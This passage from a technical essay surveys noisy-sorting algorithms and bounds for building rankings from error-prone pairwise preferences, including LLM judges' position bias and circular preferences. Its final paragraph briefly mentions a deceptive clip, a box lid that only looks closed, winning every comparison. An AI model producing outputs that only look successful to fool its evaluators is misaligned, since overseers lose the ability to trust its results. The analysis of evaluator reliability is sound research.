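The tests favour the method in two ways. The true rankings for the sushi and the images came from Bradley–Terry fits to all the available data, which gives an advantage to any method that ends with the same kind of fit, though the competing methods here all shared it. More importantly, the errors were independent. In the image test a computer generated every answer from the fitted model, and in the sushi test a repeated question usually went to a different person. If one evaluator kept making the same mistake, the fit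 would have much less information with which to correct it.

Repeated sorting also uses comparisons that could go toward ranking more clips. With quicksort, ten sorts of 1,000 clips take about 110,000 comparisons, enough to sort more than 7,000 clips once. The experiments don't test that trade-off, because each one ranks a fixed set of items.

### SortCMA and where to repeat a question

Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, use sorting to tune the settings of a robot or sensor when nobody can write down a score to aim for. Their system, SortCMA, builds on a standard search method called CMA-ES. It works in rounds:

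1. Draw a batch of candidate settings at random around the current best guess.
2. Have the user compare the results in pairs until the batch is sorted.
3. Move the guess towards the higher-ranked candidates, adjust how widely to search, and draw a new batch.

When the user is satisfied, a final series of comparisons picks the overall winner from the best candidates of all the batches. SortCMA sorts with Timsort, a hybrid of merge sort and insertion sort that uses binary insertion for short lists.

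Keselman and colleagues tested SortCMA on four mathematical functions that are hard to minimise, reversing each answer with a fixed probability. The search still approached the minimum at an exponential rate over a wide range of error rates. The largest errors often came from the final sort across the best candidates of each batch, so the researchers suggest asking each question in that sort several times.

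A wrong answer in an early batch does limited harm because SortCMA uses the ranking only to decide how much weight each candidate gets. In a batch of 12, the best candidate has a weight of 1.87, the second 1.18 and the sixth 0.08, so swapping two candidates in the middle hardly changes the guess. The next batch also brings new candidates and answers, which can correct the search. But if the evaluator rejects the best candidate in the final sort, that candidate is lost because no later batch can correct the mistake.

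Repeating only those last questions takes few extra questions. Suppose there are 15 batches and the user finds the winner by comparing each batch's best candidate with the best so far, which takes 14 questions. If 5% of answers are wrong and the true best candidate is equally likely to come from any batch, that candidate wins 68% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 94% and adds 28 questions.

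SortCMA also worked with real users. Keselman and colleagues used it to tune the 35 settings of a commercial depth camera for sharper edges in about 30 minutes. They also tuned a simulated robot to move through crowds, and 113 people rated the results in four settings. SortCMA's robot was among the best rated in all four. When the same people ranked videos that didn't mark collisions, it came first in one setting, tied for first in another and lost in the other two.

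During tuning, users could let a simple automatic rule choose when two results looked alike, and in later rounds they did so nearly half the time. Designers collecting preference data could also use such a rule for close calls, where a wrong answer does little harm, but the labels would then partly reflect the rule rather than the evaluator.

With only one sort, no later batch will make up for an early mistake, so a designer should repeat the early questions, as in a search tree. In merge sort, these questions come from the short merges. For 1,024 items, the first four rounds contain a third of the comparisons, but mistakes in them cause 79% of the inverted pairs. If errors are independent and p is 5%, asking each question in those rounds three times would raise the total from about 8,900 comparisons to 14,800 and remove roughly two thirds of the inverted pairs. Tripling every question would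 take 26,800 comparisons and remove about 85%.

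## Insertion that can go back: the cost of correcting independent errors

Repeating only the early comparisons of a sort removes the most damaging mistakes and leaves the rest. Getting every item in its right place takes more comparisons. How many more depends on the method, the error rate and how close the items are. The methods here rely on errors being independent, so repeating a comparison can give a better answer. At first, we also assume that every comparison has the same error rate p.

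### Asking the same question many times

The simplest protection is to ask each question r times, where r is odd, and take the majority answer. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, gives

chance of a wrong majority ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(r/2)

At p = 25%, the bracket is 0.75, and 97 is the first odd number of repeats that brings the bound below one in a million. The bound is a little pessimistic, and 79 repeats would be enough. With 97 repeats each, the 8,977 comparisons of binary insertion for 1,000 items become about 871,000 answers, which would take one person between 726 and 1,209 hours. That is longer than it would take to compare all 499,500 pairs once. The chance of even one wrong majority is then below 1%.

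Longer lists also need more repeats of each comparison. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) show in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* that merge sort with a fixed number of repeats can't stay reliable as the list grows, because the number of comparisons increases while the chance of error in each one stays the same. With 97 repeats at p = 25%, a sort of ten million items would still contain about 13 wrong majorities.

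To keep the overall chance of failure below δ in a sort with d comparisons, each majority may be wrong with probability at most δ/d. By the bound above, r must grow in proportion to log(d/δ). Since d is about n log n, the total number of answers grows in proportion to n log² n.

### Stopping at a clear lead

Most of the 97 answers are unnecessary. If the first 15 all favour the same item, the other 82 are not needed. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Yuzhou Gu and Yinzhan Xu analyse the obvious improvement, which is to stop asking once one item is far enough ahead.

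Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the item it supports by (1 − p)/p, which is 3 at p = 25%. Answers for opposite sides cancel, so the odds depend only on the lead, the difference between the two items' counts. A lead of 13 gives odds of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million to one. The correct item's lead grows by an average of 1 − 2p = 0.5 per answer, so the evaluator needs about 26 answers to reach 13. Stopping at that lead reduces the total for 1,000 items from 871,000 answers to about 233,000. The required lead still grows with log n, so the total still grows as n log² n.

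Smaller leads are worth using if a few false labels are acceptable. At p = 5%, a lead of two leaves an error rate of 0.28%, compared with 0.7% for the best of three. It takes 2.2 answers per question on average.

### A search that can climb back

Majority voting settles each question before it moves to the next. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, instead let the search move on after only a few answers and return if later answers reveal a mistake. To insert an item into a sorted list:

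1. Start with the whole list as the current stretch.
2. Check that the new item belongs in the current stretch by comparing it with the items at both ends. The whole list needs no check.
3. If either check fails, go back to the previous, larger stretch.
4. If both checks succeed, compare the new item with the middle item and move to the half that the answer indicates.
5. Once the stretch is a single gap between two neighbours, keep checking its ends. Add one to a counter when the checks succeed and take one off when they fail. If they fail with the counter at zero, go back to the larger stretch.
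6. After a fixed number of steps, stop and insert the item in the gap that the search has reached.

The counter prevents a single late mistake from dislodging an item that has passed many checks. It also stops the search from accepting the first gap it enters.

This example again uses the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, with item 3 to insert. As before, the evaluator wrongly prefers 3 to 8 the first time and answers everything else correctly.

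| Step | Current stretch | Check of the ends | Comparison with the middle | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole list | none | beats 8 (wrong) | down, to above 8 |
| 2 | above 8 | loses to 8: fails | none | back to the whole list |
| 3 | whole list | none | loses to 8 | down, to below 8 |
| 4 | below 8 | loses to 8: succeeds | loses to 4 | down, to below 4 |
| 5 | below 4 | loses to 4: succeeds | beats 2 | down, to between 2 and 4 |
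| 6 | between 2 and 4 | beats 2, loses to 4: succeeds | none | counter rises to 1 |

Plain binary insertion used three questions and left 3 above 8. The new search has used nine and found the right gap. The mistake itself added two steps, one in the wrong direction and one back.

If the evaluator had made the same mistake again in step 2, the search would have compared 3 with 12 and moved to the stretch between 8 and 12. The next check would have compared 3 with 8 again, and recovery would have taken two steps back instead of one. Recovery works from any depth because a stretch that doesn't contain the item's true place always has at least one end on the wrong side of the item. Correct answers to the checks will therefore send the search back towards the point where it went wrong.

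### Why the search arrives

The search's distance from the correct gap is the number of moves it needs to get there. A step with correct answers reduces this distance by one, or raises the counter if the search is already at that gap. A step with a wrong answer undoes at most one such move. Feige and colleagues require each step to go the right way with probability at least 2/3, which a designer can arrange by repeating each question a few times. At p = 25%, for example, a majority of five answers is right 90% of the time, so three such majorities are all right 72% of the time.

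After m steps, the search has then made an average net progress of at least

(2/3)m − (1/3)m = m/3

In a list of 1,000 items, the correct gap is about ten moves from the start, so an average search reaches it within 30 steps. Some searches take longer, but over m steps the average progress grows in proportion to m, while random variation grows only in proportion to √m. The chance that a search has not reached the gap therefore shrinks exponentially as m increases. To keep that chance at q in a list of n items, the number of steps has to be proportional to log n + log(1/q).

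Setting q = δ/n for each insertion keeps the overall chance of failure when sorting n items to at most δ. The total number of comparisons is then proportional to n log(n/δ), or n log n for a fixed δ, which is one logarithmic factor less than majority voting needs. Feige and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The saving matters less in practice than the formula suggests because the constant is large. By a rough calculation at p = 25%, placing 1,000 items with this search takes close to 900 questions per item, about the same as majority voting with 97 repeats. With a million items, the search needs roughly 2,000 questions per item and majority voting needs 2,800. Voting until one item has a clear lead takes fewer questions than either method at both sizes. The 1994 method is still important because it showed that an evaluator's mistakes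 need not add a second logarithm to the number of questions, and later methods reduced the constant.

Feige and colleagues also show that finding only the best of n items takes a number of questions proportional to n, with no logarithmic factor. Their tournament pairs up the items and asks one question per pair in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and two more in each later round. Because few pairs remain when the repeats become numerous, the whole tournament takes fewer than 3n questions. The chance of losing the best item is at most a constant times the error rate, and a designer can reduce it by multiplying the number of questions per pair in every round. This would suit a system like SortCMA, which needs a single winner.

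### The lowest possible cost

Gu and Xu found the exact constant for sorting long lists. Any method that sorts correctly with a probability approaching 1 needs about

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n log₂ n

answers, and they give a method that achieves this. Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. It is 1 if the evaluator never errs and 0 if the answers are coin flips.

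The first term is the number of comparisons needed to find the order. An order of n items contains about n log₂ n bits, and each answer provides at most I(p) bits. The second term is the number of comparisons needed to confirm the order of neighbouring items. Even if a ranking is probably right, confirming it requires comparing each pair of neighbours until the chance of a mistake is below about 1/n.

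| Error rate p | Finding the order | Making sure of neighbours | Total multiple of n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.15 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 |
| 25% | 5.30 | 1.26 | 6.56 |

Before this result, the best constant Gu and Xu could cite at p = 10% was 6.21, from Wang and colleagues, and the best proven minimum was 1.88. Gu and Xu use an easier version of the problem to show that a method needs both terms in full, because the same answers cannot count toward both. They divide the true ranking into small groups of neighbours and suppose that any question about two items in the same group reveals only that they belong together. Finding the order of the groups still takes almost as many questions as the whole first term. Questions within groups do not count toward that term, but real sorting needs them to separate neighbours.

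Their method divides the work in the same way. It reliably sorts a random sample of about n/log n items, which takes relatively few comparisons because the sample is small. It then finds the approximate place of every other item between two sampled ones, accepting a modest error rate. This leaves a small group of items in each gap. The method sorts each group very carefully, checks both ends for misplaced items, and inserts those again.

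Methods that insert items one at a time can't reach the minimum. Each insertion must confirm the new item's position relative to the neighbours on both sides, so the second term counts twice. At p = 25%, this raises the multiple from 6.56 to 7.82.

### What 1,000 items would cost

The constants describe very long lists and are too low for a list of 1,000. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, offer a bound that holds at any size. Their search gives every possible place in the list a weight. Each answer lowers the weight of the places it contradicts relative to the others, and the next question goes to an item that divides the total weight roughly in half. The search never has to climb back because it never rules anything out. A place that lost weight through a wrong answer regains it as correct answers come in. If the item is equally likely to belong in any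 of N places, the search finds the right one with failure chance q after an average of at most

(log₂ N + log₂(1/q) + 3) / I(p)

answers. Items that arrive in random order meet this condition. The next table compares the method with the two kinds of voting, with at most a 1% chance of any mistake in the whole ranking. The figures for the last two methods are upper limits on the average.

| Error rate p | Fixed number of repeats | Voting until a clear lead | Weighted search |
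|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81,000 | 37,000 | 31,000 |
| 5% | 153,000 | 50,000 | 39,000 |
| 10% | 260,000 | 79,000 | 53,000 |
| 25% | 871,000 | 233,000 | 149,000 |

Stopping at a clear lead gives most of the saving and requires only a tally. The weighted search saves a further 16% to 36%.

A reward model probably doesn't need a perfect ranking. At p = 5%, plain binary insertion uses about 9,000 answers and gets at least about 5% of the labels wrong. Asking each question until one item leads by two takes about 20,000 answers and reduces the share of false labels to around 0.3%. Making it nearly certain that no labels are false takes 39,000. A designer could instead use those 39,000 answers to sort about 3,700 clips without correction and get almost seven million labels, of which at least one in twenty would be false.

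*Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) approaches the same trade-off differently, by letting the two halves of a search overlap so that each answer discards less than half of the remaining places. A larger overlap makes the search longer but less likely to fail. This should help most with close calls, since the correct place for an item near the pivot remains a candidate whichever way the evaluator answers. One careless answer would still rule out the correct place for an item far from the pivot.

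### More confidence, and questions fixed in advance

How much does extra certainty cost? Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, prove that the average number of answers needed to sort n items with failure chance δ is proportional to

n log n / I(p) + n log(n/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p))

The first term doesn't depend on δ, and the second grows only with its logarithm. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about as many extra answers as reducing it from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Voting shows the same pattern on a small scale. At p = 25%, increasing the required lead by one takes about two more answers and makes a wrong result a third as likely.

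Zhu and colleagues also calculate how many questions are needed if the designer must write them all before seeing any answers. Finding one item's place in a sorted list then takes a number of questions proportional to n, compared with log n when each question can depend on earlier answers. Sorting takes a number proportional to n² log n, compared with n log n. A sort has to compare all the neighbours directly, and because nobody knows in advance which items those are, a fixed list of questions has to cover every pair thoroughly.

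LiRE is therefore efficient because it waits for each answer, but this is also a practical limitation. A sorting method can instead wait for a whole round of answers. Feige and colleagues describe a randomised method that sorts n items in a number of rounds proportional to log n, with n questions in each round. A large group of evaluators could answer each round in parallel.

### Close items cost the most

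The analysis so far assumes that every pair has the same error rate. Feige and colleagues' guarantee also holds if some comparisons are easier than assumed, but not if some are harder, and neighbours in a ranking are usually harder to compare.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, let every pair have its own unknown error rate, as long as the evaluator prefers the better item more than half the time. Let Δ be the amount by which this probability exceeds one half for the item's most difficult comparison, usually with a neighbour. Their method, iterative insertion ranking, needs a number of answers for each item proportional to

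(1/Δ²) × (log log(1/Δ) + log(n/δ))

The factor 1/Δ² dominates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is about 19 for items with a score gap of 1 and about 1,600 for items with a gap of 0.1, so the closer items take about 86 times as many comparisons to separate.

Because the method doesn't know Δ, it starts with a large guess. It tries to insert the item using a search like the one from 1994, repeating each question often enough for a Δ of the guessed size. If the guess is too large, the answers are too mixed and the search usually ends without choosing a position. The method then tries again with a smaller guess and more repeats. A poor guess rarely puts an item in the wrong place, because the search accepts a position only after its counter gets well ahead. Even for very close items, the counter at a wrong position is no more likely to gain a point than to lose one. The double logarithm in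 the formula comes from not knowing Δ beforehand.

An advantage over earlier methods is that the number of comparisons for each item depends only on that item's difficulty. Suppose two of 1,000 items are 0.1 apart and all the other gaps are about 1. A method that uses enough comparisons for the smallest gap on every item would need about 70 times as many as one that adjusts to each item. Ren and colleagues compared their method with several others in simulations where the evaluator was right about 60% of the time on the hardest pairs. Their method needed far fewer comparisons, and the number grew in proportion to n log n for n items.

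If all the items are close, no method can help much. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with scores 0.1 apart, even a designer who knows the error rate would need about 2,800 answers per pair of neighbours, voting until one item has a clear lead, to reduce the chance of a wrong order to one in a million. All 999 pairs would take 2.8 million answers, which is more than a year of full-time work. A single search tree without correction got all but 1.3% of the labels right with about 11,000 answers.

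Designers can avoid most of these comparisons by treating close items as interchangeable. Ren and colleagues describe earlier methods that accept any ranking in which no pair is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance ε. The number of comparisons these methods need per item is proportional to 1/ε². If the order of two items doesn't matter when the evaluator would favour the better one less than 60% of the time, ε is 0.1. The factor for items 0.1 apart then falls from 1,600 to 100. LiRE's groups of equal clips serve a similar purpose.

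Showing the evaluator more items at once doesn't avoid the extra questions either. Ren and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to questions that ask for the favourite among several items, and prove that finding the exact order still takes as many questions as comparing pairs in the worst case, up to a constant factor. But if the evaluator almost never errs, choosing among m items reduces the number of questions by a factor of about log₂ m.

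### What the guarantees assume about evaluators

All these guarantees require the evaluator's errors to be independent each time a question is repeated. In the worked example, four of the nine questions compared 3 with 8, so a search that climbs back depends on independence as much as voting does. A person who sees the same two clips for the fourth time will probably remember their earlier answer, and if the evaluator makes persistent errors, more repeats only add support for the wrong answer.

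Independence can also fail in milder ways, for instance when a tired evaluator makes several mistakes in a row. Yunbei Xu's *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) shows that a version of the 1994 search can still work in such cases. Xu allows mistakes to depend on everything that came before, and some may be certain. Xu limits only how likely any particular history of right and wrong answers can be. At an error rate of 5%, this condition would allow about one certain mistake after every 220 ordinary answers, or a run of ten after 2,200.

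The search still finds the right place with any chosen probability. If the errors stay well within the limit, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to the depth of the search, as it does with independent errors. At the limit, the bound grows with the cube of the depth. Xu doesn't establish whether the search would fail beyond the limit.

Most of the methods also require the error rate, or at least an upper limit on it. If a designer assumes 5% and stops each vote at a lead of five, fewer than one result in a million should be wrong. But if the evaluator is actually wrong 20% of the time, about one result in 1,000 will be wrong, and a sort of 1,000 items will contain about nine mistakes. Iterative insertion ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't require an assumed rate.

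Asking several people the repeated questions makes it more plausible that the errors are independent, but people differ in accuracy. Since the number of questions needed grows with 1/Δ², an evaluator who is right 60% of the time has to answer 16 times as many as one who is right 90% of the time. *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) extends iterative insertion ranking to a group of evaluators whose accuracy is unknown. The method is designed to identify the most reliable evaluators during sorting, so that the number of extra questions becomes small compared with the number needed when asking the best evaluator from the start.

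People may also disagree because they want different things. Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank AI models by their average value to users when each user has their own Bradley–Terry scores, in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by a score gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. A will win about 53% of the comparisons, although B has the higher average score. Asking more people one question each will only make the designer more confident in wrongly ranking A above B.

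The remedy is to ask the same person about the same pair several times, which shows how strong that person's preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats per person has to grow with the logarithm of 1/g, where g is the smallest difference in average score that the ranking must detect. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average. But they assume that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, and existing data rarely includes repeats. In an early data set they cite from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

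## When asking again brings the same wrong answer

The search that climbs back corrects a mistake by asking an earlier question again, so it can't correct a mistake that the evaluator repeats every time. Asking other people doesn't help either if they misread the clip in the same way. A language model with its randomness switched off usually repeats its answer, whether right or wrong.

With persistent errors, no method can guarantee the exact order, but comparing an item with many others can keep it close to its true place.

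### How little repeated votes add

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked language models acting as judges the same questions several times, with some randomness enabled. They measured the correlation ρ between the errors in a judge's votes, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

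To predict the accuracy of a majority vote, they assume that each question has its own chance of a correct vote. These chances follow a beta distribution, whose two parameters depend on the judge's overall accuracy a:

α = a(1/ρ − 1), β = (1 − a)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is high, the judge gets some questions right nearly every time and the others wrong nearly every time. This formula's predictions were within two percentage points of the measured accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. The formula gives 80.7% at ρ = 0.7 and 80.0% at ρ = 0.95.

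A consistent judge can also be mistaken for a good one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges with the randomness setting at zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement, yet they had the strongest bias towards one of the two answer positions.

### Two neighbours and one answer

Suppose A and B are next to each other in the true order, and comparing the same pair of items always gives the same answer, which is wrong with probability p. Every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so only the direct comparison can show which of the two is better. A method that relies on this comparison orders A and B incorrectly with probability p, and without it the method can only guess.

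We can divide the true ranking of 1,000 items into 500 separate pairs of neighbours. With p = 5%, the chance of ordering all 500 correctly is at most 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in 100 billion, even with an answer for every pair of items and unlimited computing time.

Items further apart are easier to order because the items between them provide evidence. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017), in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors*, prove that any method puts two items k ranks apart in the wrong order with probability at least

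½ × (p/(1 − p))^(2k−1)

The exponent is the number of answers that would have to change for the two items to trade places: one for their direct comparison, and two for each of the k − 1 items between them. At p = 5%, the bound is 2.6% for neighbours and 0.007% for items two ranks apart. It falls quickly, but a rare mistake has many chances to occur in a long list. So no method can guarantee that the largest displacement grows more slowly than log n, or that the expected total displacement grows more slowly than n.

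### The order that contradicts the fewest answers

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, showed that these limits are achievable. They look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If an order contradicts d of N answers, the chance of seeing those answers when that order is true is

p^d × (1 − p)^(N−d)

Since p is below one half, this is largest when d is smallest. So if all orders were equally likely beforehand, the order with the fewest contradictions is also the most likely one.

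If the evaluator always prefers 3 to 8 but judges the other 44 pairs correctly among the same ten items (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 14), the true order contradicts one answer. Placing 3 just above 8, as the search tree did, contradicts four, because the evaluator correctly preferred 4, 5, 6 and 7 to 3. The method therefore chooses the true order, which contradicts fewer answers. But if the only mistake were preferring 7 to 8, an order with those two swapped would contradict no answers, and the method would choose that wrong order.

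Placing an item far from its true position inverts many pairs. An order with d inverted pairs can fit the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. At p = 5%, the chance of this is about one in 16,000 for ten inverted pairs and one in 90 million for twenty.

There are many possible wrong orders, so a proof has to add up these small chances. Braverman and Mossel first show that it is unlikely that any order with a large total displacement fits the answers better than the true one. This limits the total to order n. A single item could still end up far from its true position if its new neighbours had moved too, since its new position might then contradict few answers. But so many neighbours would have to move that the total would exceed the limit. With high probability, the largest displacement is therefore only of order log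 n.

As a rough guide, with 1,000 items and p = 5%, there is less than a 1% chance that some order with a single item misplaced by 13 or more ranks fits the answers as well as the true order does.

Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is hard in general. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav tried checking all n! orders and found it infeasible for all but tiny sets. This method also often produced several equally good orders. In the simplest case, an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and three different orders each contradict one answer. For random sets of preferences over four options, which could include missing comparisons, there were 3.39 equally good orders on average.

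Braverman and Mossel add items to the list one at a time to avoid checking every possible order. Their method compares each new item with blocks of items already there and takes the majority result within each block. Once it has found the item's approximate place, it only has to consider local rearrangements. The method needs a number of answers proportional to n log n, but the proven upper bound on its computing time is n raised to a power that exceeds 100,000 at p = 5%.

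The constant for the number of answers is also large. With the proof's settings at p = 5%, inserting one item into a list of 1,000 could take about 1,100 questions, more than it would take to compare the item with everything in the list once.

### Faster algorithms and their limits

Later methods need far less computing time. All the methods in the table keep the largest displacement to order log n with high probability, and all except the one from Klein and colleagues also have a proven limit of order n on total displacement.

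| Method | Growth of computing time | Error rates covered |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and Mossel, 2007 | a very high power of n | below 1/2 |
| Klein and colleagues, 2011 | n² | up to 1/20 |
| Window Sort, 2017 | n² | below 1/16 |
| First n log n algorithm, 2018 | n log n | below 1/16 |
| RiffleSort, 2025 | n log n | below 1/4 |

Geissmann and colleagues designed the last three. Window Sort, from their 2017 paper, is the simplest:

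1. Compare every pair of items and rank the items by their number of wins.
2. Choose a smaller window around each item's current place, count only its wins over items inside the window, and rank the items again.
3. Keep halving the window until only the closest items are left.

With 1,024 items and p = 5%, about 51 of the answers about each item are wrong. Random variation in these mistakes typically shifts an item's number of wins by about seven. Smaller windows leave out the answers about distant items, which add errors but no longer help to place the item exactly.

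In 100 simulated runs at these settings, items ended up 0.54 ranks from their true places on average, and the largest displacement was 9. At most 0.1% of pairs were therefore inverted, although 5% of the answers were wrong. At p = 25%, which is outside the range the proof covers, the average displacement was 4.9 ranks and the largest was 54.

Plain binary insertion does much worse because it cannot detect mistakes. A wrong answer at the first pivot moves an item by about a quarter of the list on average, and sometimes by nearly half. With 1,000 items and p = 5%, about 50 items would get a wrong answer at the first pivot. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles these distances, while the bound of order log n grows by only a constant amount.

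Window Sort needs an answer for every pair, though. It can correct errors in a complete set of comparisons, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed, which is what made sorting attractive.

In *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) found a way to search without comparing every pair. To check an earlier answer, the search compares the new item with a neighbour of the old pivot. If the evaluator always prefers 3 to 8, for example, asking about 3 and 7 gives a new chance of a correct answer. Nearby items can stand in for one another as long as the list is roughly sorted.

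*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) presents RiffleSort, which uses this search to build the list in batches. It starts by sorting a random sample of about √n items. Then it finds approximate places for a batch of new items, inserts them all at once, and compares nearby items to tidy the list. Each batch roughly doubles the list, and the tidying stops small displacements from growing with each batch.

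This latest improvement raised the limit on p from 1/16 to 1/4, but the higher limit applies only if every pair has the same error rate. If evaluators may make no errors on some pairs, as is often the case with obvious comparisons, every pair's error rate must be below 1/11. People often exceed that rate on close pairs. Researchers don't yet know whether an algorithm with the same running time can handle every p below 1/2.

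The proof also applies only to lists of at least 40 billion items, even with the smallest constants it allows. RiffleSort may work well on shorter lists, but a designer can't use the proof to work out how many questions it would take to sort 1,000 clips.

A designer could apply the idea of comparing an item with its neighbours to an ordinary sort. After binary insertion, the evaluator could compare each item with the items two and three places below it. This would add at most about 2,000 questions for 1,000 items. An item placed far too high would usually lose both comparisons, and the designer could then insert it again using different pivots. The check would catch isolated mistakes but might miss a group of items that moved together.

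### Sorting with language models as judges

Language models are now often used to judge text, and their answers are cheap enough that comparing every pair is sometimes practical. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used language models to rank search results. They gave the model a search query and two passages and asked which passage was more relevant. Then they swapped the order of the passages and asked again. If the two answers disagreed, they recorded a tie.

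They built rankings from these comparisons in three ways. The first compared all pairs and counted wins, with half a point for a tie. The second used heapsort, a sorting algorithm that needs about n log n comparisons for n passages. The third made ten bubble-sort passes, starting from the order produced by BM25, a keyword-based search method. For 100 passages, the third method takes about 1,000 comparisons, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare all pairs.

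The next table gives results for FLAN-UL2, the largest model tested. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a method selects and orders the top ten passages. Touché is one of the seven collections in the average, and TREC 2019 is a separate test.

| Procedure | Average of seven collections | Touché | TREC 2019 | TREC 2019 from reversed BM25 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.8 | 29.7 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
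| Heapsort | 49.8 | 25.8 | 71.9 | not reported |
| Ten bubble-sort passes | 53.6 | 37.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| BM25 alone | 45.2 | 44.2 | 50.6 | not applicable |

The same model scored nearly four points higher on average with bubble-sort passes than with heapsort. Reversing the starting order hardly affected the all-pairs method but lowered the bubble-sort score by eight points. The bubble-sort passes also did well on Touché, where BM25 alone beat the model. Ten passes leave much of the BM25 order in place, so they probably did well because they kept information from BM25, a different evaluator.

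*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced PairS, which runs merge sort on a model's judgments, using the probability the model assigns to each answer. The basic version always follows the more likely answer. Another version keeps both possibilities when the model is unsure, carries several partial rankings forward, and drops the least likely ones as the merge continues.

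When GPT-3.5-turbo judged the coherence of news summaries, keeping several rankings raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.42. It made no difference with GPT-4-turbo, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to that model's more transitive preferences.

PairS scores a ranking by multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring items only. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions would require asking about every pair. Scoring only neighbours can miss a persistent mistake. If a judge always prefers 3 to 8, the ranking 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 3, 10, 12, 14 matches the judge's preferences for every pair of neighbours. The four contradictions appear only when 3 is compared with 4, 5, 6 and 7.

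For large sets, PairS sorts a sample, such as 100 stories, and places the rest by binary search. This keeps the number of comparisons proportional to the number of stories, but it again makes the method vulnerable to a mistake at the first pivot, as plain insertion is.

The best sorting algorithm may also differ between human and model evaluators. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) counts calls to the model instead of comparisons, and favours quicksort because it allows many comparisons to run together. But at a small, constant error rate, quicksort puts about twice as many pairs in the wrong order as a balanced search tree does, so the faster method may produce a less accurate ranking.

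### Position bias and circular preferences

Many model judges still depend on the order in which they see two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the answers produced inconsistent judgments on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Yang and colleagues found lower rates on LLMBar, from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 12–15% for the MiniMax models.

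Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices between the first and second positions departed from an even split. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can average near zero, so a low figure doesn't prove that swapping the order of the answers has no effect.

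The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points in that test, which used chatbot answers. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 cases in which swapping the order affected Haiku's judgment. Haiku chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one.

If a sort always shows the new item first and the pivot second, a judge that favours the second item will push new items down the ranking. Randomising the positions removes this consistent push but leaves individual mistakes. Asking in both orders exposes many of those mistakes, but it doubles the number of comparisons, and the sort then needs a rule for ties when the two answers conflict. It is still more useful than repeating the identical question, because swapping the order should not affect the answer.

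Evaluators can also have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, generally more often when the systems being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo had more of them than GPT-4-Turbo, whether or not the systems were close. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reduce the problem by rewording the instructions had limited success.

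### What a different evaluator adds

Some persistent errors create no contradictions. The guarantees for sorting assume that mistakes on different pairs are independent, but a deceptive clip, like the one of the box lid that only looks closed, may win every comparison, so that ranking it first contradicts none of them. Likewise, a judge that always prefers the longer text gives transitive answers, and comparing more texts only confirms the ranking by length.

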